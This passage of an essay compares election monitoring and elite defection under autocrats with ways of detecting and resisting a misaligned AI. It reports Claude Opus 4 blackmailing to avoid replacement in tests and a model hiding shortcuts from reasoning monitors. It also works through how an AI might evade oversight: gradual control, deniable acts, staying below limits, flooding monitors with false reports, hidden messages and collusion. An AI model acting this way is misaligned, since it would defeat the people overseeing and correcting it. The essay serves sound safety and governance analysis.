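Evidence from tests is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when it faced replacement in experiments set in a fictional company. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and reported that it had removed the behaviour from newer models. People who accept that account will see a training fault that the company has fixed, but others may suspect that newer models have only learned not to show the behaviour.

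Timing is a bigger problem. By Carlsmith's reasoning, an AI that weighs its chances would openly refuse only when it expected to get away with it. People who waited for this clearest signal could by then have no means left to respond.

Regular shutdown drills could provide part of the signal earlier. Operators would switch off major AI systems on published dates, perhaps twice a year, and anyone could see whether the systems had stopped. An AI that was biding its time would pass every drill, so passing would prove little about its aims. But the drills would show which hospitals or banks could no longer manage without these systems, and people would notice if an operator asked to be excused.

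### Acting without giving people a signal

An autocrat who holds elections has to face the voters on some day. An AI could try to gain power without ever creating such a day. The three ways considered here are all inferred from how focal events work.

The AI could gain control gradually. Suppose AI makes 10% of the important decisions in running a country's electricity supply, and the share grows by five percentage points a year. After ten years it makes 60% of them. People who would have protested at a jump from 10% to 60% may never protest, because no year was noticeably worse than the one before. Rákosi's salami tactics also relied on small steps, but each step had a victim who knew about it. With AI, the people handing over the decisions might be pleased with each step, and they might be right that the AI makes better decisions.

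An AI could also keep each step deniable by making a harmful act look like a software fault or a misunderstood instruction. This could delay a response even if most people privately believed the act was deliberate. If they thought others accepted the innocent explanation, they would lack common knowledge and might all wait, like the white Americans in Kuran's example who overestimated support for segregation.

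The third way is to choose the timing. Pinochet's side picked the exact day of the Chilean vote and announced it five weeks ahead, but it could not delay the vote past the end of the presidential term. An AI might have more freedom to wait until its likely opponents were busy with a war or a financial crisis, or to provoke a confrontation before they were ready, in the hope that their failure would discourage another attempt.

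A limit that people agree on and publish in advance is the best answer to gradual change. In the electricity example, the fifth year's increase would be as small as the others, but it would cross a published limit of 30%, and everyone would know this and know that everyone else knew it. The limit has to be low enough that people can still act once it is crossed, but it does not have to mark the exact point where the danger begins, just as an election date does not have to mark a change in the ruler's competence. People also have to agree in advance on how they will respond, because if a system crossed the limit and nothing happened, they would learn that they could not rely on each other.

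A published line helps less against deniable acts, but an agreement could reduce arguments by basing the response on what a system did, regardless of why. In the Philadelphia case, such a rule might have required a pause after any false statement to the police, without anyone having to decide whether the model or its instructions were at fault. Strict rules like this would cause false alarms, and members who tired of them might stop responding.

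The AI would also know where the limit was and could stay just below it. Ivanov's estimate suggests how much ability could grow beneath a fixed limit if people chose the wrong measure, so they would sometimes need to revise the limit. OpenAI's proposal would let limits loosen as safety methods improve, but a series of small, well-argued relaxations could become another form of gradual change, especially if AI systems helped write the arguments. A coalition could let members tighten the limits at any time but loosen them only by a public vote on a date fixed years ahead.

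## What would do the work of an independent vote count?

A published limit on AI is useful only if rivals can agree that a system has crossed it. Oppositions have a similar problem on election night, because the officials who announce the result often answer to the ruler. They usually solve it with a parallel count, as Chile's opposition did in 1988.

### How a parallel count works

The organisers send observers to a random sample of polling stations. The observers watch the voting all day and record the result after the station's staff count the ballots, according to *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025), a guide from WFD, a British foundation that supports democracy abroad. They fill in standard forms and report to a central office, according to a handbook by the National Democratic Institute (NDI) in Washington. Statisticians at that office can estimate the national result within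 hours.

The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose the ruler's share of the vote varies between stations with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 15 percentage points. With 1,000 stations, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × 15 / √1,000 ≈ 0.9 points.

With 100 stations, the margin of error would be about 2.9 points. If the ruler claims 52% and a count of 1,000 stations finds 44%, chance in the selection of stations cannot explain the gap. The formula assumes that the stations are similar in size and were chosen at random. It does not account for observers who could not reach the ruler's strongholds.

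A parallel count is also more reliable than an exit poll. NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count* explains that people may lie to a stranger about how they voted, whereas observers collect figures from ballots that officials have counted. A parallel count may also confirm that the ruler won, which gives the losers a reason to accept defeat. Officials who know a parallel count is under way may decide not to cheat, according to NDI.

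### Serbia in 2000

Four law students and a professor founded the Center for Free Elections and Democracy (CeSID) in 1997, after months of protest against stolen local elections. Danko Cosic, its deputy director in 2000, tells its story in International IDEA's *Serbia* (2025). For the election of 24 September 2000, in which Vojislav Koštunica of the united opposition challenged President Slobodan Milošević, CeSID sent 6,042 volunteers to about 5,000 of the country's 10,673 polling stations. Less than three weeks before the election, police had raided its offices, taken its equipment and detained activists. CeSID had expected something like this and had set up backup offices, keeping its main office as a decoy.

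The authorities would not let CeSID's observers in, so they copied the results that each station had to post at its entrance. Cosic trusted these sheets because opposition parties had people watching inside, and because earlier fraud had taken place in the district election commissions, which the figures had not yet reached.

Its results gave Koštunica about 56% and Milošević about 35%. According to the OSCE, a European security organisation, the head of the election commission then pulled a piece of paper from his pocket and announced, without any discussion in the commission, that Koštunica had 48% and Milošević 40%. Those figures would have meant a second round, because Koštunica had not passed 50%.

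CeSID's stations were not a random sample. Assuming they were about the same size as the rest, the official figure could still have been right if Koštunica won only about 42% at the stations CeSID did not cover. CeSID's count also left out Montenegro. According to a table in Central Europe Review, CeSID had Koštunica at 56.9% and the opposition had him at 52.5%, a large difference for two counts of the same election. But both had him above 50%, and so did the Radical Party, which had no wish to help him and whose leader was an ally of Milošević. Its figure was 54.6%, according to OHR's *RTRS News Summary, 25 September 2000* (2000). The agreement of all three that he won more than half the vote is stronger evidence than the size of any one count.

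The counts also changed what Serbs could expect of each other. Crisis Group reported that Koštunica led a pre-election poll by 35% to 23%, yet 46% of voters expected Milošević to stay in office. CeSID, which could not get onto television, published its results on billboards, posters and flyers. According to OHR (2000), the opposition refused to take part in a second round and threatened to disrupt every institution in Serbia unless the commission showed its data. Milošević fell on 5 October, after mass protests and after some of the security forces changed sides.

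### Venezuela in 2024

Venezuela's opposition had better evidence but a worse outcome. Caracas Chronicles' *Actas* (2024) explains that each voting machine prints a tally sheet, which the candidates' witnesses sign before the machine sends its figures to the electoral council. On 28 July 2024, officials and soldiers at several polling stations stopped the printing or took the sheets by force. The opposition still collected more than two-thirds of the sheets within 24 hours, according to ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets*.

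Venezuela's electoral council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González by 51.95% to 43.18%. According to the Colombian election monitors MOE (2024), there should have been 30,026 tally sheets. The opposition published scans, and Jennie Lincoln, the head of the Carter Center's observation mission, said the mission had reviewed 24,533 of them, or 81.7% of the total. She told Chamorro in the interview *The records confirm that Edmundo Gonzalez obtained 70% of the votes* that González had won by about two to one.

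With so large a share, it hardly matters which stations were included. If the missing machines recorded as many votes each as the others, and all of those votes went to Maduro, González would still have had about 55%. The government could then defend the official result only by calling the sheets forgeries, which it did. But its own party's witnesses held copies of the same sheets, as Lincoln pointed out in Newsday, so it could have produced them. When the Carter Center (2025) published its final report, the council had still not released results by polling station.

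Maduro stayed in office anyway, and the government opened an investigation into González and other opposition members. The United States toppled Maduro about a year and a half after the vote, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. By October 2026 the opposition leader María Corina Machado was back in the country and pressing for an election, according to La República's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026). Estrategia & Negocios' *Delcy promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero evita fijar una fecha* (2026) reports that Rodríguez had promised one, with a renewed electoral authority and foreign observers, but had set no date. Asked whether she would run, Rodríguez said she didn't know (Mann, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*, 2026).

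A count can therefore make the truth common knowledge without making anyone act on it. In Venezuela, people could look up their own polling station's results online and knew that others could do the same. Maduro still stayed in power until a foreign power removed him, and even then the winner did not take office.

### What would people have to count about an AI?

Rival companies and governments would need to agree on at least three things: what AI systems have already done wrong, what they can do, and whether they have goals that people do not want.

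AI incidents are the most like ballots, since each one either happened or did not. But Venezuela's opposition knew how many tally sheets to expect, so it could work out how much the missing ones could change the result at most. Nobody knows how many AI incidents there have been. Even a developer may not have a reliable total. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed a break-in.

Researchers can test capabilities, but they may disagree about what the results mean. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether Anthropic's models could dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A coalition that had promised to act at that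 threshold would first have argued about whether the models had reached it.

Goals are the hardest to assess. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing", because companies do not yet make standard claims that an auditor could show to be false.

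One source of evidence is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. It is more like an exit poll than a vote count, because it is an account of behaviour and can be misleading. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving much better. Google presents the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Pollsters likewise get more honest answers from people who do not fear punishment.

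Records of what a model did are better evidence, though a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Observers inside the companies

In the White House Accords of September 2026, AI companies also pledged to work with independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The company says it cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators will examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*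 (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the reports.

An outside assessment is harder to check if the developer can redact it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions affected them. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern. But readers had to take METR's word for much of the argument, as Venezuelans would have had to take the opposition's word if it had announced the vote total but withheld most of the tally sheets. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reader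 might have reached a different conclusion.

In a METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the risk that Anthropic's models were misaligned. They worked under older terms, which let them see only the company's internal report and let Anthropic veto their review, though it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. That is a good reason to let evaluators see unpublished evidence, even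 if they cannot share all of it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a more limited arrangement in November, with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of the evaluators, also says that the access is not comparable to an employee's. It describes six weeks of unpaid work by staff whom OpenAI has to approve. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

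The rule about internal models could hide the most important findings. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). CeSID collected its figures early for a similar reason. Transluce's full findings will at least go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

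Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and considers the programme welcome but short of Altman's promise. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also say publicly when a refusal has weakened its conclusions, a right that its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. Readers then learn that something is missing, but not whether it would have changed the result.

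Independent evaluators are also harder to find for AI than for an election. CeSID could train thousands of ordinary volunteers, but few people can evaluate an advanced AI, and many of them work for the companies that build it. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes moving from Anthropic to METR. Someone with that background knows where to look for problems but may also have friends at the company being inspected.

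### Monitoring that rival states could both trust

The closest thing so far to a shared count is METR's assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Rival companies are easier to compare when one evaluator uses the same procedure for all of them. But all four companies are American, and they had a say in what METR could disclose.

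The United States and China would find it harder to agree on an evaluator. Each would want to inspect the other's systems without revealing its own secrets. The inspectors might suspect that the host's measuring equipment was rigged, and the host might suspect that the inspectors' equipment was copying secrets.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes monitoring the specialised chips that developers need for large training runs. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep enough records to prove how they had produced the model, and inspectors would later compare the snapshots with those records without taking the model away. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could quietly stockpile them.

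As in a parallel count, inspectors could check a sample. If 1% of a country's chips were doing forbidden training and inspectors checked 300 at random, they would pick at least one of those chips about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works only if the inspectors know about all the chips and the snapshots are genuine. The checks would show how a country trains its models, which could help enforce a limit on training, but not whether a permitted model had dangerous goals.

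Venezuela's tally sheets suggest a way for rivals to share findings. Witnesses for opposing candidates signed the same sheet, and each side kept a copy. Inspectors from two countries could likewise both examine the equipment, watch the measurement together, sign the result and each take a copy home. Either government could still reject an unwelcome finding, but it would have to explain why its own inspector had signed it.

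### Why AI evidence is harder to count

Ballots are simple and physical, and anyone who can read numbers can check the total. Evidence about an AI is technical, and there is often far too much of it for people to read. One person spending a minute on each of the roughly 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for break-ins would need about 4,000 working years, so developers use AI tools to search for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic's risk report even includes Claude's review of the report's risk assessment.

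Random sampling solves this problem for elections because the result depends on an average. With AI, a single rare act might matter most. If four dangerous transcripts were hidden among 481 million, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a one in 120,000 chance of including any of them. People could still check the AI tools by reading a sample of the transcripts that a tool had passed as harmless. They would learn whether the tool often missed common problems, but little about whether it missed the rarest ones.

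A misaligned AI could therefore spoil the evidence in ways Milošević could not. If it helped with the monitoring, it might overlook its own misconduct or that of its copies. It could also produce many false reports. Suppose an office receives 20 true reports of incidents a month and has time to investigate 100 reports. If it also receives 20 false ones, it can investigate them all, but if it receives 2,000 that it cannot tell from the true ones, it will investigate only about one of the 20 true reports. People would also learn that most reports were false, and might dismiss a true one or expect others to dismiss it. This is all inference, but the AI would only need to make people doubt every count, not persuade anyone that it was safe.

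Some of the safeguards that oppositions use would still help, such as paper records, which nobody can change from a distance. A developer could not print hundreds of millions of transcripts, but it could compute a short digital fingerprint of each day's records and give printed copies of the fingerprint to its rivals. If anyone later changed the records, they would no longer match the fingerprint. A match would prove only that nobody had altered the records since the fingerprint was made, so it would not help if the AI had written false records to begin with.

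Numbered forms would help against floods of false reports. Each Venezuelan voting machine should produce one signed tally sheet, so thousands of forgeries would show up as duplicates. An incident office could likewise prioritize reports that come from a registered site and carry a named person's signature. It would need a separate channel for whistleblowers who could not safely sign, and that channel would be easier to flood.

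It also helps to have several counts, provided they are independent. If each of three evaluators has a 10% chance of missing a serious problem, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they all rely on the same AI tool and their mistakes come from that tool, the chance may be close to 10%. Serbia's three counts came from organisations with different interests, but AI evaluators would also need different tools. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has stressed that tests should be repeatable, which would let one evaluator check another's work.

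People on site can ask employees questions and notice what the records leave out, such as an undeclared computer. But an AI or its developer could also try to influence the people on site, and anyone who wants to discredit a count can attack the people who do it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March 2026 and probed METR's systems in May. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near misses.

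AI evaluations are also much slower than parallel counts. CeSID had results by the morning after the vote, before the authorities had announced any. On 5 November, METR published its judgement that models from mid-July, 16 weeks earlier, might have crossed an early warning threshold. If a coalition had only a few weeks before an AI became too strong for it to stop, a finding that took this long would arrive too late. Evaluators could report sooner if they worked inside the company all the time and were allowed to publish a short warning before finishing the full report.

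## Who would defect from the AI's side?

Venezuela's opposition could prove that it had won, but the generals stayed loyal to Maduro, who remained in office. Marcos and Milošević fell after disputed elections because some of the people they relied on stopped obeying them. A ruler cannot run the ministries, count the votes and shoot at crowds alone, so elite defection often decides whether a stolen election stands. An AI that still needed people or other AI systems might also lose if enough of them changed sides.

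### Why insiders leave together

An army officer considering defecting from a ruler has to guess whether the ruler will fall. Suppose staying loyal is worth 10 if the ruler survives and nothing if the ruler falls. Defecting is worth 8 if the ruler falls, but means prison, a loss of 20, if the ruler survives. Defecting is the better choice only if the ruler's chance of falling is above 30/38, or about 79%. As in Singh's account of coups, that chance depends largely on what other officers do.

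Making a failed defection less dangerous lowers the threshold. If the officer stood to lose 5 instead of 20, a 65% chance would be enough.

*Strategic Uncertainty and Elite Defections in Electoral Autocracies* tests a similar idea using the careers of 15,013 deputies and ministers in 12 countries. It predicts that insiders leave when they have a good opportunity to build on discontent among voters and other insiders. Defections were more common in regimes that relied on many factions but had weak party machinery, and they increased during economic downturns.

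Brownlee (2012) describes how stronger ruling parties in Egypt and Malaysia kept their insiders. When disgruntled leaders seemed about to form a faction, the party drew them back by guaranteeing them a say in national policy. Even without such a party, a crisis may not be enough to make people leave. Sinanoglu notes in *Elite Defection Under Polarization* that defection is rarer than people assume, and that elites often choose not to defy the ruler even when money is short or politics is unstable. That fits the officer's calculation, because a crisis can double a ruler's chance of falling and still leave it well below 79%.

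### The Philippines in 1986

Brownlee contrasts the Philippines with Egypt and Malaysia. Marcos called an early presidential election for 7 February 1986, and his opponents united behind Corazon Aquino. Two days after the vote, about 30 of the election commission's computer operators walked out, saying the totals on the public tally board did not match their own figures.

On 22 February the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the deputy chief of the armed forces, Fidel Ramos, withdrew their support from Marcos and shut themselves in two military camps in Manila. Enrile had little to lose by then, because officers close to him had been planning a coup, Marcos had found out, and Enrile expected to be arrested within hours.

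The rebels had only a few hundred soldiers, and Marcos could probably have crushed them that night. But Cardinal Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, asked people over Catholic radio to protect them, and hundreds of thousands filled the avenue between the camps. Marines with tanks turned back rather than drive through the crowd. On 24 February a helicopter unit with orders to attack landed inside one of the camps and joined the rebels. Marcos fled the next day.

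The crowd made changing sides much safer, because Marcos could no longer punish the defectors without killing civilians in front of the world's cameras. Each unit that refused an order also gave the next unit more reason to think he was finished.

### Kenya in 2002

Kenya's defectors were politicians who left Moi's party because of his choice of successor. He picked Uhuru Kenyatta, the son of Kenya's first president, who had little political experience, over several senior figures who had expected a chance at the job. Raila Odinga left, though he had merged his own party into Moi's only that March. So did the former cabinet minister Kalonzo Musyoka and George Saitoti, whom Moi had just dismissed as vice-president.

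In October the rebels joined the existing opposition behind Mwai Kibaki, who won in December by 62% to 31%. They brought their regional supporters with them, which weakened the ruling party and enlarged the coalition. Moi won back one of the rebels before the election, Musalia Mudavadi, who became vice-president and then lost his seat in parliament.

Most of these defectors had served Moi for years and left when he blocked their careers. A coalition that accepted only people with clean records would have turned many of them away.

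### Hungary in 2022 and 2026

In 2022, the joint list of six Hungarian opposition parties lost to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, by 34% to 54%. Péter Magyar, who beat Orbán four years later, came from Orbán's own side. He was a lawyer who had held posts in state-owned companies and had been married to a justice minister. He broke with the government in February 2024, after news that Hungary's president had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child sexual abuse. He then took over Tisza, which was a tiny party at the time.

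On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, on a record turnout of 79.6%, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026). Some reports, including OSW's *Elections in Hungary*, give 138 seats because they use the election-night count. Tisza gained three more constituencies when officials counted the postal votes and those cast away from home.

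Several small opposition parties stood aside for Magyar, including Momentum, a liberal party that had been on the joint list in 2022. But the Democratic Coalition, which had also been on that list, and the satirical Two-Tailed Dog Party both ran. Neither won a seat, and the Democratic Coalition received just over 1%. Voters had abandoned these parties whether or not their leaders withdrew.

OSW suggests that Tisza mobilised people who had not voted before and people disillusioned with the existing opposition. A former insider may be good at this, because voters who distrust the ruler's usual critics can still believe someone who used to work for him. Magyar also left when Orbán looked secure, when the officer would have judged the odds too poor to defect. Few ministers followed Magyar, but the opposition didn't need them to, because Orbán accepted defeat on election night. It would have been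 harder to remove a ruler who meant to ignore the result.

### Who could leave an AI?

Nobody has yet had to choose between people and a hostile AI, so we can only infer who might defect from its side. The possible defectors are the developer's staff, public officials, people the AI has recruited, and other AI systems.

The developer's staff are the closest parallel to Magyar. They know how the system behaves out of public view, and outsiders who would not believe a campaigner may believe them. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining work there and at OpenAI. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his letter drew more than 100 million views within days, and that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate then backed the same bill.

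Officials matter because they decide where an AI may operate. A minister can cancel a contract and a general can take a system off a network, but only if the ministry and the army can still work without the AI.

The people an AI has recruited might include a contractor who rents servers for an anonymous client, or a politician whose campaign it has helped. They may not know whom they are working for, and if they find out, fear of prosecution could make them more reluctant to leave. Competition authorities face a similar problem with firms that secretly fix prices, and many authorities offer immunity to the first firm to confess. The same offer to an AI's helpers would give each of them a reason to come forward before the others.

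Unlike Marcos's officers, any of these people may be on the AI's side without knowing it. Enrile knew that he served Marcos, but an engineer who maintains a misaligned AI may sincerely believe that it is safe, and the AI may have encouraged that belief. The engineer would have to discover that the AI is misaligned before considering whether to defect.

### What protects a whistleblower in late 2026?

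Kokotajlo, whose essays on the conquistadors appeared earlier, was an OpenAI researcher until 2024. When he left, he refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the dangers the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

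California partly changed this with SB 53, a law signed in September 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees responsible for managing the most serious risks are now protected when they report a danger, even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Other employees are protected only when they report a breach of the law, which includes false statements by the company about such risks.

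The law also covers one sign of a misaligned AI. According to the text on FindLaw, it is a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The developer must report such an incident within 15 days. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe the developer has failed to report one can tell the authorities.

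SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, which is trivial for companies with revenues above $500 million, though the employee can also sue.

Protection elsewhere is uneven:

- In Connecticut, a ban on retaliation similar to California's took effect on 1 October 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois passed a comparable law in July, but most of it takes effect only in January 2027.
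- New York's AI safety law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The state's general whistleblower law does cover dangers to the public, even to a single person.
- In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had protection against retaliation since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Koivula and Koch add that it extends to contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people send documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously.
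- The United States still had no federal law of this kind in August 2026. A bill introduced in May 2025 would protect AI employees who report any "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that it could leave out evaluators who test models under contract. In June two senators proposed adding a version that covers contractors to the annual defence bill.

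These laws make a failed defection less dangerous for an engineer, as the crowd in Manila did for the rebel officers. An employer can still dismiss someone and give another reason. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports on one such dispute, in which a former engineer sued Elon Musk's AI company.

They also protect people from an employer, not from an AI. If the company's anonymous channel ran on computers the AI could read, the AI might identify the complainant before the board did. It would be safer to use a telephone hotline, meet in person, or go to a regulator that did not use the same AI to sort its mail.

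### When machines replace clerks and soldiers

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who sometimes refuse orders. In 1973 President Richard Nixon's attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Nixon, and the deputy attorney general also refused. Soldiers have often declined to take part in coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from this dependence and examines what would happen to the check it places on rulers if machines did the work.

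An AI workforce might never refuse orders. The paper describes a scenario in which a military hurriedly buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots would then obey illegal orders. Strikes would no longer stop the economy if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped with the coup. The robots would not need to outnumber the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene.

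Davidson and colleagues mainly consider a human ruler who uses obedient machines. Part of their argument becomes stronger when the AI itself is the ruler. A human plotter has to make the machines loyal by altering their training or instructions, and hope nobody notices. A misaligned AI might not need to do this if its copies already shared its goals.

Other parts of the argument are weaker when applied to an AI. A president can order the army to buy robots, but an AI lacks that authority and would have to wait for people to automate the army for their own reasons. It also might not control the machines, because systems from different developers may have different goals, and even copies of one system might behave differently after further training.

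Davidson and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which someone stages a coup with AI systems that only seem loyal and governs for a while before the systems take power for themselves. They think people are less likely to try this with an AI that is obviously misaligned. Evidence of misalignment could therefore lead an ambitious general or executive to oppose the AI, even if they cared nothing for democracy.

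One proposed remedy is a rule that armed forces should buy AI systems from several independent suppliers, so that nobody who controlled one supplier's systems could use them to seize the state. This would work against a misaligned AI only if the other suppliers' systems did not join it.

### Would rival AIs side with people?

On the hopeful view, AI systems with different goals have no natural loyalty to one another. A secret plot among them would be fragile because a single informer could ruin it, just as a single holdout can ruin a coalition that needs everyone's agreement. Copies of one model would be safer partners for each other, since they would probably all make the same choice about whether to inform.

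People could also reward an AI for exposing a plot, perhaps with a guaranteed supply of computing power or a promise not to delete it. An AI with modest goals might prefer this to the risk of trying to take over the world. It might also have more reason to trust people, who have courts and a habit of keeping contracts, than the other plotters, who are by definition willing to lie and break the law. In O'Neill and colleagues' board game, AI players broke their deals with each other when it suited them. But courts do not currently enforce contracts with AI systems, so an informer would have to trust the people who made the promise, or those people would have to appoint a human trustee to carry it out.

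*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* takes the opposite view. It imagines a tribe that tries to profit from the rivalry between two colonial powers. The powers hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, and one of them takes the tribe's offer seriously. But the tribe loses because the powers' envoys rarely see it, while they meet each other constantly. At each meeting they bargain over the offer, until they find a trade that suits both powers better than anything the tribe could propose.

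The essay also gives more technical reasons why AIs might bargain well together. They might predict each other's choices because they reason alike, hide messages to each other in ordinary text, or jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals. People could not safely join in building such a successor, since they would have no way to check its goals. The essay presents these methods as plausible, but its argument does not depend on them.

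The conquest of Mexico somewhat supports the pessimists. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent about 900 men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. The captive Aztec emperor exchanged messages with Narváez and had reason to hope that the Spaniards would destroy each other. Cortés defeated Narváez in a night attack, promised Narváez's men gold, and recruited most of them.

A reader's reply to the essay draws a different historical comparison, with the Allies in the Second World War. Partly aligned AI systems, which care about people to some extent, might form an alliance with people at its centre. The misaligned ones would then have to form a counter-alliance with less to hold it together. This seems reasonable if many systems are partly aligned, but people would have to know which ones.

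The essay's argument from communication depends on AIs being able to talk to each other more freely than to people. People can partly control this, at least at first, by keeping systems on separate networks and questioning each one alone. They may also be able to judge a simple accusation, such as one system's claim that another has tried to copy itself to outside computers. Accusations about the hidden purpose of a complicated technical plan would be much harder to judge, and a misaligned AI could make false ones to turn people against a system that was on their side.

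### An economist's model of rival superintelligences

Rivalry between AIs might help people even if no AI ever told the truth. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models a superintelligence that doesn't care about people but wants something they produce, such as zinc for making paperclips.

If people can still punish theft, and punishing it is worth the trouble, the AI buys the zinc rather than stealing it. Thompson then assumes that the AI has become too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less, so the AI has to choose between one large theft and a smaller one every year.

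Let *G* be what it gains by taking everything at once, *M* what it gains each year by taking a moderate share, and *L* what it can still get each year after people have left. Let *w* be the value it places on a gain next year compared with the same gain today. It limits itself to the moderate share when

*w* ≥ (*G* − *M*) / (*G* − *L*).

With *G* at 100, *M* at 40 and *L* at 20, the AI holds back if it values a gain next year at least 75% as much as the same gain now. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be this patient, since it could keep backups of itself and expect to exist for a very long time. Trying to make AIs safer by having them care only about the near future could therefore backfire once the AIs were powerful.

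The rivals in this model are thieves competing for the same victims, and they never change sides. People benefit because they can move, but they have nowhere to go if the AIs collude or one becomes far stronger than the rest. Thompson argues that a patient AI would still leave them enough to keep working, because people who lose everything produce less the next year. The formula is the same, except that *L* is now what the AI can take from people who have given up. In the bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to steal, and people protect themselves by producing only what they need until it pays them in advance.

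Thompson regards these results as fairly optimistic, and they show that a powerful AI without good intentions may have reasons for restraint. But if an AI taxes people forever and they cannot remove it, it has still taken over. Thompson accepts that the same logic could describe slavery.

### Why defections help most early on

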